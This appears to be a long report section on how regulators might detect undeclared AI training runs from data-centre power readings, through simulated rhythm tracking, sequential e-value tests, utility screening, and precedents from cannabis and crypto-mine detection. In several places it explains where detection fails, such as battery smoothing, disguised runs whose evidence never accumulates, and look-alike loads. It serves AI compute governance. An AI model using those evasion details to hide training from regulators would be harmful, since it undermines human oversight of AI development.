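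The sample of harmless workloads is even less complete. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they left out services that answer many users at once, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. Answering many users at once is the main work of an inference data centre, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown. They also tested only Nvidia chips, although Google and Amazon run many AI jobs on chips of their own design.

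A cloud provider could fill many of these gaps, because it has thousands of chips doing real work and customers who could confirm what their jobs were. For whole data centres, the published evidence so far comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a simulated building's total power draw.

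## Recognising training from electricity data

A regulator could use electricity data to recognise training at a known data centre, or to find a data centre that nobody has declared. Researchers have mainly used simulations to test whether training can be recognised, because data-centre companies keep their power recordings private. The search for undeclared sites has precedents, since utilities and police have long used electricity records to find cannabis farms and illegal cryptocurrency mines.

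### Why training makes a building's power pulse

Chips draw less power while they exchange results than while they compute, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each iteration of a training run. Kimpson and colleagues base their simulation on published measurements, in which computing takes up 55–80% of each iteration and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The simulated runs complete 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second, or 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (Hz).

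This pulse shows up in the building's total power because the chips change together. If 20,000 chips all draw 100 watts less at the same moment, the total falls by 2 megawatts (MW). If each chip's draw rose or fell by 100 watts independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 14 kilowatts (kW). Tests on one chip are therefore a poor guide to a whole building. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to exchange data with.

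In the simulation, power use during inference fluctuates a great deal across a wide range of frequencies, with no steady rhythm. A chatbot service adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing, and new prompts cause short bursts of power use at random times.

The time each iteration takes also changes during a training run. An iteration finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run, sometimes by tens of percent and for tens of seconds to hours. This spreads the run's signal over many frequencies, so a test that looks for a single exact frequency over several minutes can miss it.

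### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also need to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. Cut the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. Measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency within each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
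3. Divide each strength by the median for its frame and take the logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is high only if a frequency stands out from the others at that moment.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score.

The result of the first three steps is a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency. The score of a path through it is

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / 36

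The subtraction penalises paths that jump between frequencies. Moving to the next frequency subtracts one point, so it raises the score only if it gains more than one point of contrast over the following frames. Following a slow drift in a real run easily gains that much. In inference, strong frequencies appear here and there by chance, and a path connecting them would lose too many points moving between them.

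The Viterbi algorithm lets the software find the best of the grid's roughly 10^49 possible paths without checking them all. The best path to any frequency in one frame must extend a best path to the frame before, so the software only needs to keep 23 paths as it moves along, one for each frequency.

No formula gives the scores that harmless work produces, so Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold by simulation. They modelled a data centre that used 90% of its peak power for inference, its main job, and shared the rest among eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. These small jobs have weak rhythms of their own, so the threshold already allows for a little lawful training. They chose a threshold that at most two of 200 harmless five-minute windows exceeded, a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. With so few windows, the true rate for the same simulated building could plausibly be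 between 0.3% and 3.6%.

### Detection per five-minute window

To test detection, Kimpson and colleagues replaced the inference with a large training run whose operator made no attempt to hide it. The tracker detected training in all 200 windows when the rhythm typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, in 99% at 0.8 Hz and in 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected it in 98% of windows with no drift, but in only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A benchmark given the average spectrum of both kinds of work in advance detected training in every window, so a better method could gain at most four percentage points on this data.

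The likelihood ratio is at least 96, about three times that of Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier. If one window in 100 were training, 49% of the alarms would be real, compared with 25% for the classifier. This comparison favours the power meter, because the classifier's false alarms were measured on real chips, using a version that had also learned to recognise disguised training. A day contains 288 windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at every innocent site. This is one reason to combine windows, as Kimpson and colleagues do over a full day.

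The meter has to be reasonably fast, as this table of simulated detection rates shows.

| Readings | Averaging of each reading | Detection per window |
|---|---|---:|
| 20 a second | none | about 100% |
| 2 a second | none | about 100% |
| 20 a second | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 a second | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 a second | none | 33% |
| 1 every 2 seconds | none | no better than chance |

Averaging over one second hides a 1 Hz rhythm because each reading covers exactly one cycle and so includes the same mix of high and low power. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At two readings a second, a rhythm faster than 1 Hz shows up as a slower one, which the tracker still finds. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

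A regulator could own such a meter and seal it onto the building's supply cable, but equipment between the chips and the meter can still weaken the signal. In the simulation, electrical equipment that suppressed at least 90% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Some operators may also install batteries or other smoothing equipment to protect the grid from training loads, without intending to hide anything. A battery that fully levelled the load would erase the rhythm, so the regulator would need a second meter between the battery and the chips.

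All these percentages come from simulated readings. Published measurements support the training half of the simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real service, so the 1% false-alarm rate is the less reliable of the two figures. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy. In a real data centre, the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel out, which should help the detector. But some harmless work settles into a regular rhythm, which the simulated inference never does.

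### Harmless loads that pulse like training

Kimpson and colleagues tested such loads separately, with three classifiers that use more features of the power readings than the tracker does. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference without error. The classifiers then processed five loads that were not training, and each flagged every load in at least 97% of windows.

Three of these could plausibly occur at an innocent site:

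- a program unrelated to AI that alternates between heavy and light computing
- a power controller that switches up and down at a regular rate
- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves

The other two carried out most or all of the steps of training without producing a trained model.

The power controller has a real counterpart in the A100, whose own power management produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on separate chips would not pulse in unison. Periodic inference may be the more common problem. Running a model through a large set of test questions overnight repeats much the same cycle of computing and data transfer, and a group of servers that only process prompts might do the same.

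These are nuisance alarms, so they recur in every window. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator meters 100 inference sites and two of them do periodic batch work all day. The other 98 produce about 280 false alarms a day at the 1% rate, while the two produce about 560. Two percent of the sites would therefore cause two-thirds of the alarms, much as tiles and fertiliser cause many of the alarms at ports. If batch work and training draw power in the same way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a faster meter or a longer recording doesn't help.

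Gravitational-wave astronomers face a similar problem with their instruments and discard signals that match a catalogue of known interference. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep a similar catalogue for each data centre. The regulator would need access to the hardware to compile it, and a training run at one of the listed frequencies would escape detection.

### The same rhythm on real power lines

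*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) provides some measured evidence. Parshall added the recorded power use of real training jobs to recordings from campus power lines. The main concern is clusters of as few as 16 chips, which a developer might scatter across many sites. Parshall describes the appendices that contain the tests as AI-generated.

The real jobs cycled much more slowly than the simulated ones. One job, which fine-tuned a language model on 16 H100s, drew about 11 kW for nearly six seconds and then 8.6 kW for about four and a half. The three jobs took between 10 and 16 seconds per iteration, or 0.06 to 0.10 Hz, far below the band that Kimpson and colleagues searched. These were small jobs, and Parshall cites a measurement from a large cluster in which most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The tracker's band may therefore suit frontier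 runs, but a regulator could not rely on that. Longer frames can extend the band downwards.

Parshall set each detector's threshold from earlier recordings at the same meter, aiming for one false alarm a day, or about 14 over two weeks. Typical tests came close, but three of the 18 that compared the line's three phases (the separate live wires that carry mains power) produced between 99 and 178 false alarms each. The ordinary load on the line had changed since the week used to set the threshold. In one case, a piece of equipment began pulsing at a new frequency in the final week. Thresholds set more recently did no better than older ones.

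A standard formula, which assumes that the background noise stays the same from hour to hour, performed far worse. On a line at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it predicted about 0.1 hours with a false alarm in 120 hours, but the real number was between 37 and 110, depending on the settings. The 1% rate from the simulation may also be too low for a real site, because the harmless windows used to set the threshold came from the same model as everything else in the simulation. At a real site, the rate could rise tenfold when somebody installs a new machine. The Berkeley line also carried equipment that pulsed on and off at 1.00 Hz and at about 1.17 Hz, in the middle of the band where Kimpson and colleagues look for training.

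Detection depended heavily on the wiring. If the whole cluster drew its power from one phase, comparing that phase with the other two revealed the fine-tuning job's pulse in every hour at almost every meter. When the load was spread evenly across the phases, the job stood out clearly in only one test, and then in 32% of hours. Its pulse was about 2.4 kW on lines carrying roughly 250 to 5,500 kW, at most 1% of the load. In the main simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, by contrast, the training run accounted for 90% of the computing load's peak power. A regulator monitoring a data centre should therefore measure power at the building, not further up the line.

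Searching the whole grid for the rhythm would also produce many false alarms. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, the local lines that leave substations. If each feeder produced one false alarm a day, the total would be about 200,000 a day, or about 350 times as many as in the US ports example with a 1% false-alarm rate.

### What an ordinary utility meter records

Utilities' existing meters record too infrequently to show the power cycles of a training run. Parshall reports that smart meters normally store one figure every 15 minutes or every hour. By 2025, about 85% of US commercial meters and 81% of industrial ones were smart meters. They sample voltage and current thousands of times a second but only add the results to a running total. If a customer uses 10 kilowatt-hours in 15 minutes, the record shows an average of 40 kW but not how the power varied during that time. A training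 run whose power draw cycles at 1 Hz would complete 900 cycles within a single 15-minute reading.

Some newer meters can calculate power every second, but they made up only about 4% of US smart meters in 2021, according to an industry estimate. Sending the data is harder than measuring it, because thousands of meters share a slow radio network. Parshall found no US utility that collected data this often from commercial customers outside pilot projects. Protective equipment at the start of a feeder can often report readings up to 60 times a second, though many substations lack the connection to send them on.

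In 2026, the think tank IFP proposed power metering as one of several ways to verify an agreement on AI. But it considered none of them mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on such technologies.

Interval data can still reveal a large, steady load. Parshall estimates that an H100 and its share of the server and cooling equipment use about 1.6 kW, so 20,000 of them would draw 32 MW, as much as about 26,000 American homes. Most businesses use far less electricity at night, and their load factor, the ratio of average to peak load, is typically about 0.5. A training cluster that ran around the clock would have a load factor close to 1.

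Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and data centres that only run finished models can also have steady loads. Interval data would therefore add little about a declared data centre. It is more useful for finding a data centre whose operator claims it is something else.

### Screening customers for a hidden data centre

To estimate how many ordinary buildings such a screen would flag, Parshall took buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW and counted those whose load factor exceeded 0.9 in a typical month. In a collection of real meter readings, mostly from universities and public buildings, 6 of 796 did. In a computer model of all US commercial buildings, the share was 0.002%. The model contains about 492,000 buildings of this size, so the screen would flag roughly eight harmless buildings if the model is right and 3,700 if the real readings are representative. Neither estimate is a good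 guide, because the meter readings are not a random sample and the model is known to make loads too uneven.

Parshall also tested a screen that flagged any customer whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The test added a constant 25.6 kW, the load of a cluster of 16 H100s with cooling, to the records of 804 real meters. Among customers whose own load was one to five times the added load, the screen missed 17–26% of the clusters. With nothing added, it flagged 17 of the 804 meters, a false-alarm rate of 2.1% per meter. Also requiring the load to become steadier reduced the false alarms to four, but lost 46–69% of the clusters that the simpler screen had caught.

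Parshall estimates that 943,000 US commercial buildings have an average load above 25 kW. If the same false-alarm rates held for all of them, the simple screen would flag about 20,000 harmless buildings and the stricter one about 4,700. Both figures are far below the 208,000 false alarms a year in the port example, but each flagged building would need a visit or at least a phone call, and there might be no undeclared data centre to find.

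### How utilities find cannabis farms and illegal mines

Searches for illegal cryptocurrency mining show that electricity records can lead to hidden equipment. Malaysia's national utility uncovered 14,489 premises in a campaign against mining with stolen power between 2020 and 2025, according to government figures that Parshall cites. It watched for sudden rises in demand and checked meters for tampering. In Russia, where many people mine on cheap household tariffs, an energy official said that an inspector would visit a flat using more than 30–40% of its building's electricity. By August 2025, the electricity retailer in the Irkutsk region suspected illegal mining at more than 8,000 locations. In the five years to August 2023, it filed 1,491 lawsuits and won 855, though some of the others may still have been pending.

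In the Russian republic of Dagestan, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning. Cryptocurrency miners need a connection to work, and the load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 mining machines use. The engineers could therefore distinguish mining from heating or lighting, which they could not have done from a meter reading alone. This method would work less well on an AI training run inside one building, because the chips exchange most of their data over an internal network.

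Utilities can also look for electricity that nobody pays for. They measure what enters a feeder, subtract the readings of customers' meters and the expected losses in the wires, and treat the rest as possible theft. BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, estimated that cannabis growers were stealing 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimated that this supplied 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each with 20 to 32 kW of lighting. The utility later reported that it had cut theft by more than 80%. It only began comparing whole feeders in 2015, so most of the early reduction came from smart meters and data analysis.

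However, this method cannot find a data centre that pays its bills, because its consumption appears in both the feeder's total and the customers' readings, leaving no discrepancy between them. Utilities also have a financial reason to pursue theft and misuse of household tariffs, but not to investigate a customer who pays the commercial rate for an undeclared training cluster, so a regulator would have to ask them to look.

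The number of sites missed is harder to establish, but figures from Canada, Iran and China suggest that it was large. Before British Columbia had smart meters, BC Hydro recorded between 430 and 594 thefts a year, which Parshall estimates was perhaps a tenth of the growers who were stealing electricity. In Iran, officials said that they had seized 240,000 mining machines over three years and that about 700,000 were still running. After China banned mining in 2021, researchers at Cambridge found that its share of worldwide Bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing in August and returned to 22% in September. They attributed the recovery to underground operations.

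### How often an inspection finds something

Electricity companies sometimes publish the share of inspections that uncover theft. This share is the precision of whatever led them to inspect. The table uses figures that Parshall collected.

| Company and reason for the inspection | Share that found a problem |
|---|---:|
| Endesa, Spain, all inspections in 2024 | 17% |
| Endesa, tip-offs from the public | 20% |
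| HEDNO, Greece, large customers in tourist areas | at least 17% |
| CenterPoint, Texas, field visits | 50–60% |
| BC Hydro, leads from data analysis | over 80% |

The last figure comes from the company that sold BC Hydro the software, and the successes it covers include errors in the utility's own records. Endesa said in 2021 that half its inspections found fraud when AI helped to choose the targets, but its 2024 results work out at 71,000 cases in about 428,000 inspections, or about 17%.

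Even 17% is much higher than the precision of a port alarm, mainly because electricity theft is common. If one customer in 100 steals, a precision of 17% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20, lower than that of the invented portal test. If a method with the same likelihood ratio searched the 943,000 larger commercial buildings for a single undeclared training site, only about one alarm in 47,000 would be real. A method that works well for finding electricity thieves would therefore have to become far more selective to work as well for a much rarer target.

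Energy suppliers also get many of their leads on theft from people. In a 2013 survey of five British suppliers, data analysis produced only 8% of leads. Nearly half came from meter readers and other staff who worked on the meters, and another quarter came from tip-offs, the police and other sources. Smart meters have presumably changed this balance, since they need no reader. But a technician who visits a supposed warehouse and finds racks of chips has much stronger evidence than any load curve could provide.

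Lowering the threshold flags more innocent customers here too. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of households with high electricity use to help them find cannabis growers. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 by 2023, or from about eight times the average American household's use to about three times. Far more law-abiding households would reach the lower threshold. Sharing these lists led to a privacy lawsuit.

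### Raids that found something else

In 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm. They had heard that many people came and went at different times of day, wiring and ventilation ducts were visible, and a police drone had detected a strong source of heat. According to the police statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Police Raid Bitcoin Mining Operation*, officers instead found about 100 computers. Fortune's *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm* (2021) reports that mining Bitcoin is legal in Britain, but these miners were stealing their electricity.

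The police were right that the unit contained equipment that used a lot of power. But heat and ventilation are about equally likely at a cannabis farm and at a mine, so they could not help officers choose between the two. A sergeant believed this was only the second such mine the force had encountered in the area, so the base rate made it reasonable to expect cannabis.

Further enquiries can correct a mistaken suspicion before a raid. Snopes' *Did a Police Drug Raid Unexpectedly Find a Bitcoin Farm Instead?* examines a case in Spain in which police first suspected cannabis. By the time they entered the buildings, their enquiries had led them to expect cryptocurrency mining, which they found. Stories like these reach the news because the outcome was surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often raids go wrong.

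A search for undeclared training would have the same difficulty with cryptocurrency mines, which are also rooms full of chips that run day and night. A fast meter might distinguish the two, because in Parshall's computer models of different loads, a training job produced a regular pulse in power draw and a mine did not.

### Finding large sites from above and from grid records

Very large data centres are hard to hide. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s and their cooling equipment would need at least 5,000 square metres. Parshall also cites *How to Catch a GPU* for the claim that satellites can readily detect facilities that use more than about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 6,250 H100s at 1.6 kW per chip. At the speed assumed earlier, a site just below this size could still complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks and one of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 months. Newer chips make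 such runs easier to hide. Parshall's figures suggest that Nvidia's recent liquid-cooled servers need only about half as much power for the same computing.

There are far fewer data centres to check than cargo containers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW capacity, though there are certainly more now. If one of these 500 sites were conducting an undeclared run, the base rate would be about 40,000 times as high as in the example of one illicit container a year. Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% per site would flag only about 25 innocent sites.

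An image of a data centre doesn't show what kind of chips are inside, let alone what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart note that more than 80% of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. Cooling equipment might distinguish an AI site, but they expect that a government could disguise the difference.

Grid records can narrow the search further. A factory that secretly powers a data centre from its own generators may have to sell less electricity to the grid or make less of its usual product. In the United States, grid operators meter those sales, and power plants report their generation every month. Parshall estimates that only about fifty US industrial sites are large enough to add 30 MW without increasing their load by more than a fifth. They are mostly refineries, chemical plants, metalworks and semiconductor factories, all in industries that regulators already document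 closely.

Scher and Thiergart are much more sceptical about using electricity to find secret sites. They note that 5,000 H100s draw only about 6 MW, which many existing data centres could supply, and that a country determined to cheat could build its own hidden power supply. They differ from Parshall largely in who they assume is hiding. Parshall assumes a private company in a country whose utilities give the regulator honest data, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume a government that is breaking a treaty and could falsify the grid records or refuse to share them. They would rather track chips from the few factories that can make them.

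IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies work on finding unreported data centres with satellite images and infrared sensors, and on estimating how many chips a country has from supply-chain records. If a country had many more chips than its declared data centres could hold, inspectors would have a reason to search, even without an alarm from power records or images.

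## What counts as one screened item, and how evidence adds up over time

The portal in the earlier port example has a false-alarm rate of 1% per container, and the simulated power meter of Kimpson and colleagues has a rate of 1% per five-minute window. A container goes through the portal once, while a data centre produces 288 windows a day. If each window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent site has a 94% chance of at least one in a day. Counting a day at one site as the screened item, instead of a single window, therefore raises the meter's false-alarm rate from 1% to 94% with no change to its threshold.

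### Windows, jobs, customers, sites and runs

The base rate also depends on what counts as one item. Suppose that one of 1,000 data centres carries out an unauthorised run for 72 days, and that developers carry out 100 lawful large runs in the same year. The base rate is 1 in 101 for runs and 1 in 1,000 for sites. For five-minute windows it is about 1 in 5,100, because the run takes up about a fifth of one site's year. Comparing one detector's precision per window with another's precision per site therefore makes no sense.

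The best item to screen depends on the data. A cloud provider's bills list jobs, but a developer can divide a training run into many jobs, so Seferis and Fist add up the jobs by customer. A power meter measures a site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they contain AI chips, share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart. The buildings in a site may or may not be networked together.

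One site can contain many training runs. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, are already that large. An alarm from either would show that somebody there was training a model, but not how many runs were under way or whose they were. Developers can also spread one run over several clusters, so alarms from three sites may all come from a single violation.

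The law uses yet another item, the model. California's SB 53 counts all the computing that went into a model, including later fine-tuning, as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) explains. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations at one site and continues with another 3 × 10^25 at a second site a few months later. The model's total passes 10^26 operations, although neither run does on its own. Power meters could detect both runs perfectly without showing that they trained the same model, so a regulator would need the developer's records to connect them.

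### How many sites and large runs exist

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 large AI data centres, up from 86 in September. Their combined capacity was 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and it expects to miss many with less than 100 megawatts (MW). This search is also likely to miss undeclared sites.

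The total number of sites is therefore uncertain, but 1,000 is a reasonable round figure. The chips and other computing equipment at the 99 listed sites can draw 15.7 GW. If that is 46% of the total, unlisted sites can draw about 18 GW, which would mean some 900 sites at an average of 20 MW each. Epoch AI's range for its coverage would put the total between about 300 and 1,900. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also mentions a separate database of more than 500 clusters of AI chips. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, reports that this database covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025.

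Large models are harder to count because laboratories usually keep their training computation secret. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thought took less but could not rule out. The list dates from mid-2025, so its count is a minimum. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens more models to pass that level within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

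For models above 10^26 FLOP, there is a projection but no count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) named xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level. It projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

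But capable models do not always need that much computation. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training computation. This is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates some models' computation from their benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. If a developer trains more efficiently than its rivals, this method will overestimate its computation. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP may therefore be towards the lower end of the projection.

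Neither Epoch AI's lists nor the paper by Kimpson and colleagues records a confirmed unauthorised run. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because Epoch AI includes only models that somebody has made public, and until recently few laws required developers to declare anything. The IAEA's incident reports allow a rough guess at the base rate of nuclear smuggling, but any base rate for unauthorised training is an assumption.

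### A thousand sites under three tests

Suppose a regulator meters 1,000 sites, all of which have declared that they do only inference. One is actually doing a large 72-day training run and doesn't try to hide it, so every test detects it. The table compares three ways of using the same meters, assuming all false alarms are random.

| Screened item | Items | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
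|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five-minute window | 105 million a year | 1% per window | 1.05 million a year | 2% |
| One site for one day | 365,000 a year | 0.1% per day | 365 a year | 16% |
| One site for as long as the meter is there | 1,000 | at most 0.1% ever | at most 1 in total | at least 50% |

With five-minute windows, 1,000 sites produce about five times as many false alarms as 20.8 million containers did in the port example. The day-long test produces far fewer, but only the continuous test limits the total. Because the day-long test starts again every morning, an innocent site still has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm over a year.

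A regulator could also limit the total number of false alarms by raising the threshold for single windows. Keeping an innocent site's chance of a false alarm to 0.1% over a year would require a rate of about 1 in 105 million per window. A faint rhythm would almost never pass that threshold, even if it were present in every window for months. Adding up evidence across windows works better. At a false alarm rate of 1% per window, an innocent site averages about three alarms a day, while the site with the training run has nearly 288. Even a site that raised an alarm in only 5% of its windows would average 14 a day.

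### The continuous test

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows with a method that lets the regulator check the result at any time:

1. Compare the new window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated harmless windows, and calculate the p-value: p = (1 + number of harmless windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001.
2. Convert it into an e-value: e = 1 / (2√p).
3. Multiply all the e-values so far. The product starts at 1.
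4. Raise the alarm when the product exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm at that site. For α = 0.1%, this threshold is 1,000.

A low p-value means few harmless windows look as much like training as this one does. At a harmless site, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.01 in 1% of windows. Multiplying the p-values themselves would not work, because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks at every site, harmless or not. The e-value can be above or below 1. It is 5 when p is 0.01, 1 when p is 0.25, and 0.5 when p is 1.

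The e-value works like the payout of a bet that the site is training. A regulator starts with $1 and stakes all the money on each window. At a harmless site, the average payout per dollar is the integral of 1 / (2√p) from 0 to 1, which is 1, so the regulator can't expect to make money, however many windows go by. At a site that is training, p is usually low and the money multiplies. If every window has a p-value of 0.01, the $1 grows to $5, $25, $125, $625 and then $3,125, and the alarm sounds after 25 minutes.

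Ville's inequality, published in 1939, guarantees that the limit holds however long the regulator watches and however often anyone checks the result. Suppose the regulator stops betting once it reaches $1,000. In a fair game without borrowing, no stopping rule can raise the average above the starting $1. If a share P of harmless sites ever reached $1,000, those sites alone would contribute at least 1,000 × P dollars to the average. That contribution cannot exceed $1, so P cannot exceed 0.1%.

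### Results for day-long traces

Kimpson and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 simulated days at a harmless data centre, and it raised three false alarms. This rate of 0.15% per day-long trace (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%) is consistent with the 0.1% limit. The 2,000 days contain 576,000 windows, which would have produced about 5,760 false alarms if each window had been tested separately.

They also simulated 200 day-long training runs with the most effective disguise they found. A single window of such a run had about a 27% chance of setting off the alarm, but the continuous test flagged 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

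A simpler rule counts the windows that raise an alarm by a fixed time and flags the site if a harmless site would rarely have so many. For example, if windows are independent, a harmless site has less than a 0.1% chance of ten or more alarms in a day, while a site with alarms in 5% of its windows would reach ten on about nine days out of ten. In the simulations, this rule wrongly flagged a site on two of 2,000 harmless days. It flagged fewer of the disguised runs than the continuous test did, and the regulator must choose the observation time in advance.

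More time would not have helped detect most of the runs that were still unflagged at the end of the day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the e-values did not grow on average, so the continuous test would be unlikely ever to flag them. Under the formula for e, the product of the e-values grows over time only if the geometric mean of the p-values is below 0.25. At a harmless site that mean is about 0.37, so a run with a mean of 0.30 differs from harmless work, but its product still shrinks.

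This is partly because the formula 1 / (2√p) increases the running product quickly when the evidence is strong but shrinks it when the evidence is weak. A more cautious formula, 0.8 / p^0.2, also averages 1 at harmless sites, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the p-values had a geometric mean of 0.30, the product would grow by about 1.8% per window and pass 1,000 after roughly 33 hours. However, this formula would take longer to flag obvious training. If a run's windows have exactly the same distribution of scores as harmless ones, no formula can flag it without flagging harmless sites equally often.

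### Runs that begin after a long quiet period

In these simulations, training was under way from the first window. A real meter might monitor a data centre for a year before anyone misused it, and by then the product would be almost zero. At a harmless site, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window, and after one day it is below a trillionth of a trillionth.

After the product has shrunk during harmless use, it takes longer to reach 1,000. If training began after a harmless day and every window had a p-value of 0.01, the alarm would sound after a little over three hours instead of 25 minutes. After a harmless year, it would take about 44 days, long enough for 20,000 H100s to complete three runs of 10^25 FLOP.

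One solution is to start a new test every day while keeping the old ones going, and to divide the allowed 0.1% chance of a false alarm among them. Over ten years there would be 3,650 tests, each with a threshold of 3.65 million instead of 1,000. The chance of any false alarm at a given harmless site would still be at most 0.1%, because the tests' individual chances add up to no more than that. A run that began just as a new test started would set off the alarm after 50 minutes, twice as long as in a single fresh test. The daily tests in the table also restart every morning, but each is allowed the full 0.1%, so they produce 365 false alarms a year.

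A run also has to last long enough for the evidence to build up. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, which give the monitor more time, but larger sites can finish the same computation sooner. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If a single run could use all of that power at the speed assumed earlier, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in under five hours and 10^26 in about two days. The continuous test would probably still catch an undisguised run that short, but after five hours it would have flagged fewer than 75% of the best-disguised runs.

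### False alarms that come together

Ville's inequality guarantees the 0.1% limit only if the e-values at a harmless site are fair bets. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the p-values of separate windows are independent when the site is harmless, and this holds in their simulated data centre. They warn that it might not hold in a real one, because something in the background could persist for weeks.

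A small error can cause a false alarm in the continuous test if it persists. Suppose a new cooling controller adds a faint periodic pattern to the building's power, so that every window has a p-value of 0.1. No single window would set off an alarm at the 1% threshold, but each has an e-value of about 1.6, and sixteen of them multiply to more than 1,000. The continuous test would therefore flag this innocent site within 80 minutes. Such changes seem likely, because ordinary equipment sometimes pushed false alarms far above the intended rate in Parshall's recordings from real power lines.

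To reduce this risk, the regulator could calculate the p-values from the site's own past readings instead of simulated ones. But someone would have to confirm by other means that no training was under way when those readings were taken. The readings also go out of date when the operator installs new equipment.

False alarms can also occur at many sites at once. Suppose one company supplies the power controllers at 200 of the 1,000 sites, and a software update makes power use at all 200 follow a training-like rhythm on the same afternoon. If the chance of such an update is 0.1%, it adds only 0.2 false alarms to the expected total, but the regulator would get either none from this cause or 200 at once. A team that can investigate only one site may therefore sometimes be too small, even if the average is one false alarm in total.

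### Look-alikes do not average out

Random errors partly cancel out over time, but the rhythm of a harmless load that pulses like training does not. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 sites run such loads, for example periodic inference, around the clock. The continuous test will flag all 50, probably within the hour.

A stricter limit hardly helps. If each look-alike window has a p-value of 0.01, the product passes the threshold of 1,000 after 25 minutes. Lowering the acceptable chance of a false alarm from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the threshold to a billion, which the product passes after 65 minutes. Making the limit a million times stricter therefore delays the 50 alarms by only 40 minutes.

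The regulator therefore has about 52 flagged sites: one with an unauthorised run, at most one random false alarm on average, and 50 look-alikes. Precision is about 2%, the same as for single windows in the table, where there were no look-alikes. The 50 sites raise far fewer alarms than a million windows would, but the regulator can't tell from the meter which of the 52 sites is training. There could be far more than 50 look-alikes if the regulator allowed inference sites to do a little fine-tuning, because fine-tuning has its own rhythm.

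Some look-alikes may not set off the alarm. If a site runs a training-like batch job for one hour a night, the other 23 hours shrink the product by more than that hour raises it. With the same p-value of 0.01, the job would have to run for more than about two and a half hours a day for the product to grow in the long term.

### Twenty seconds at a port and months at a data centre

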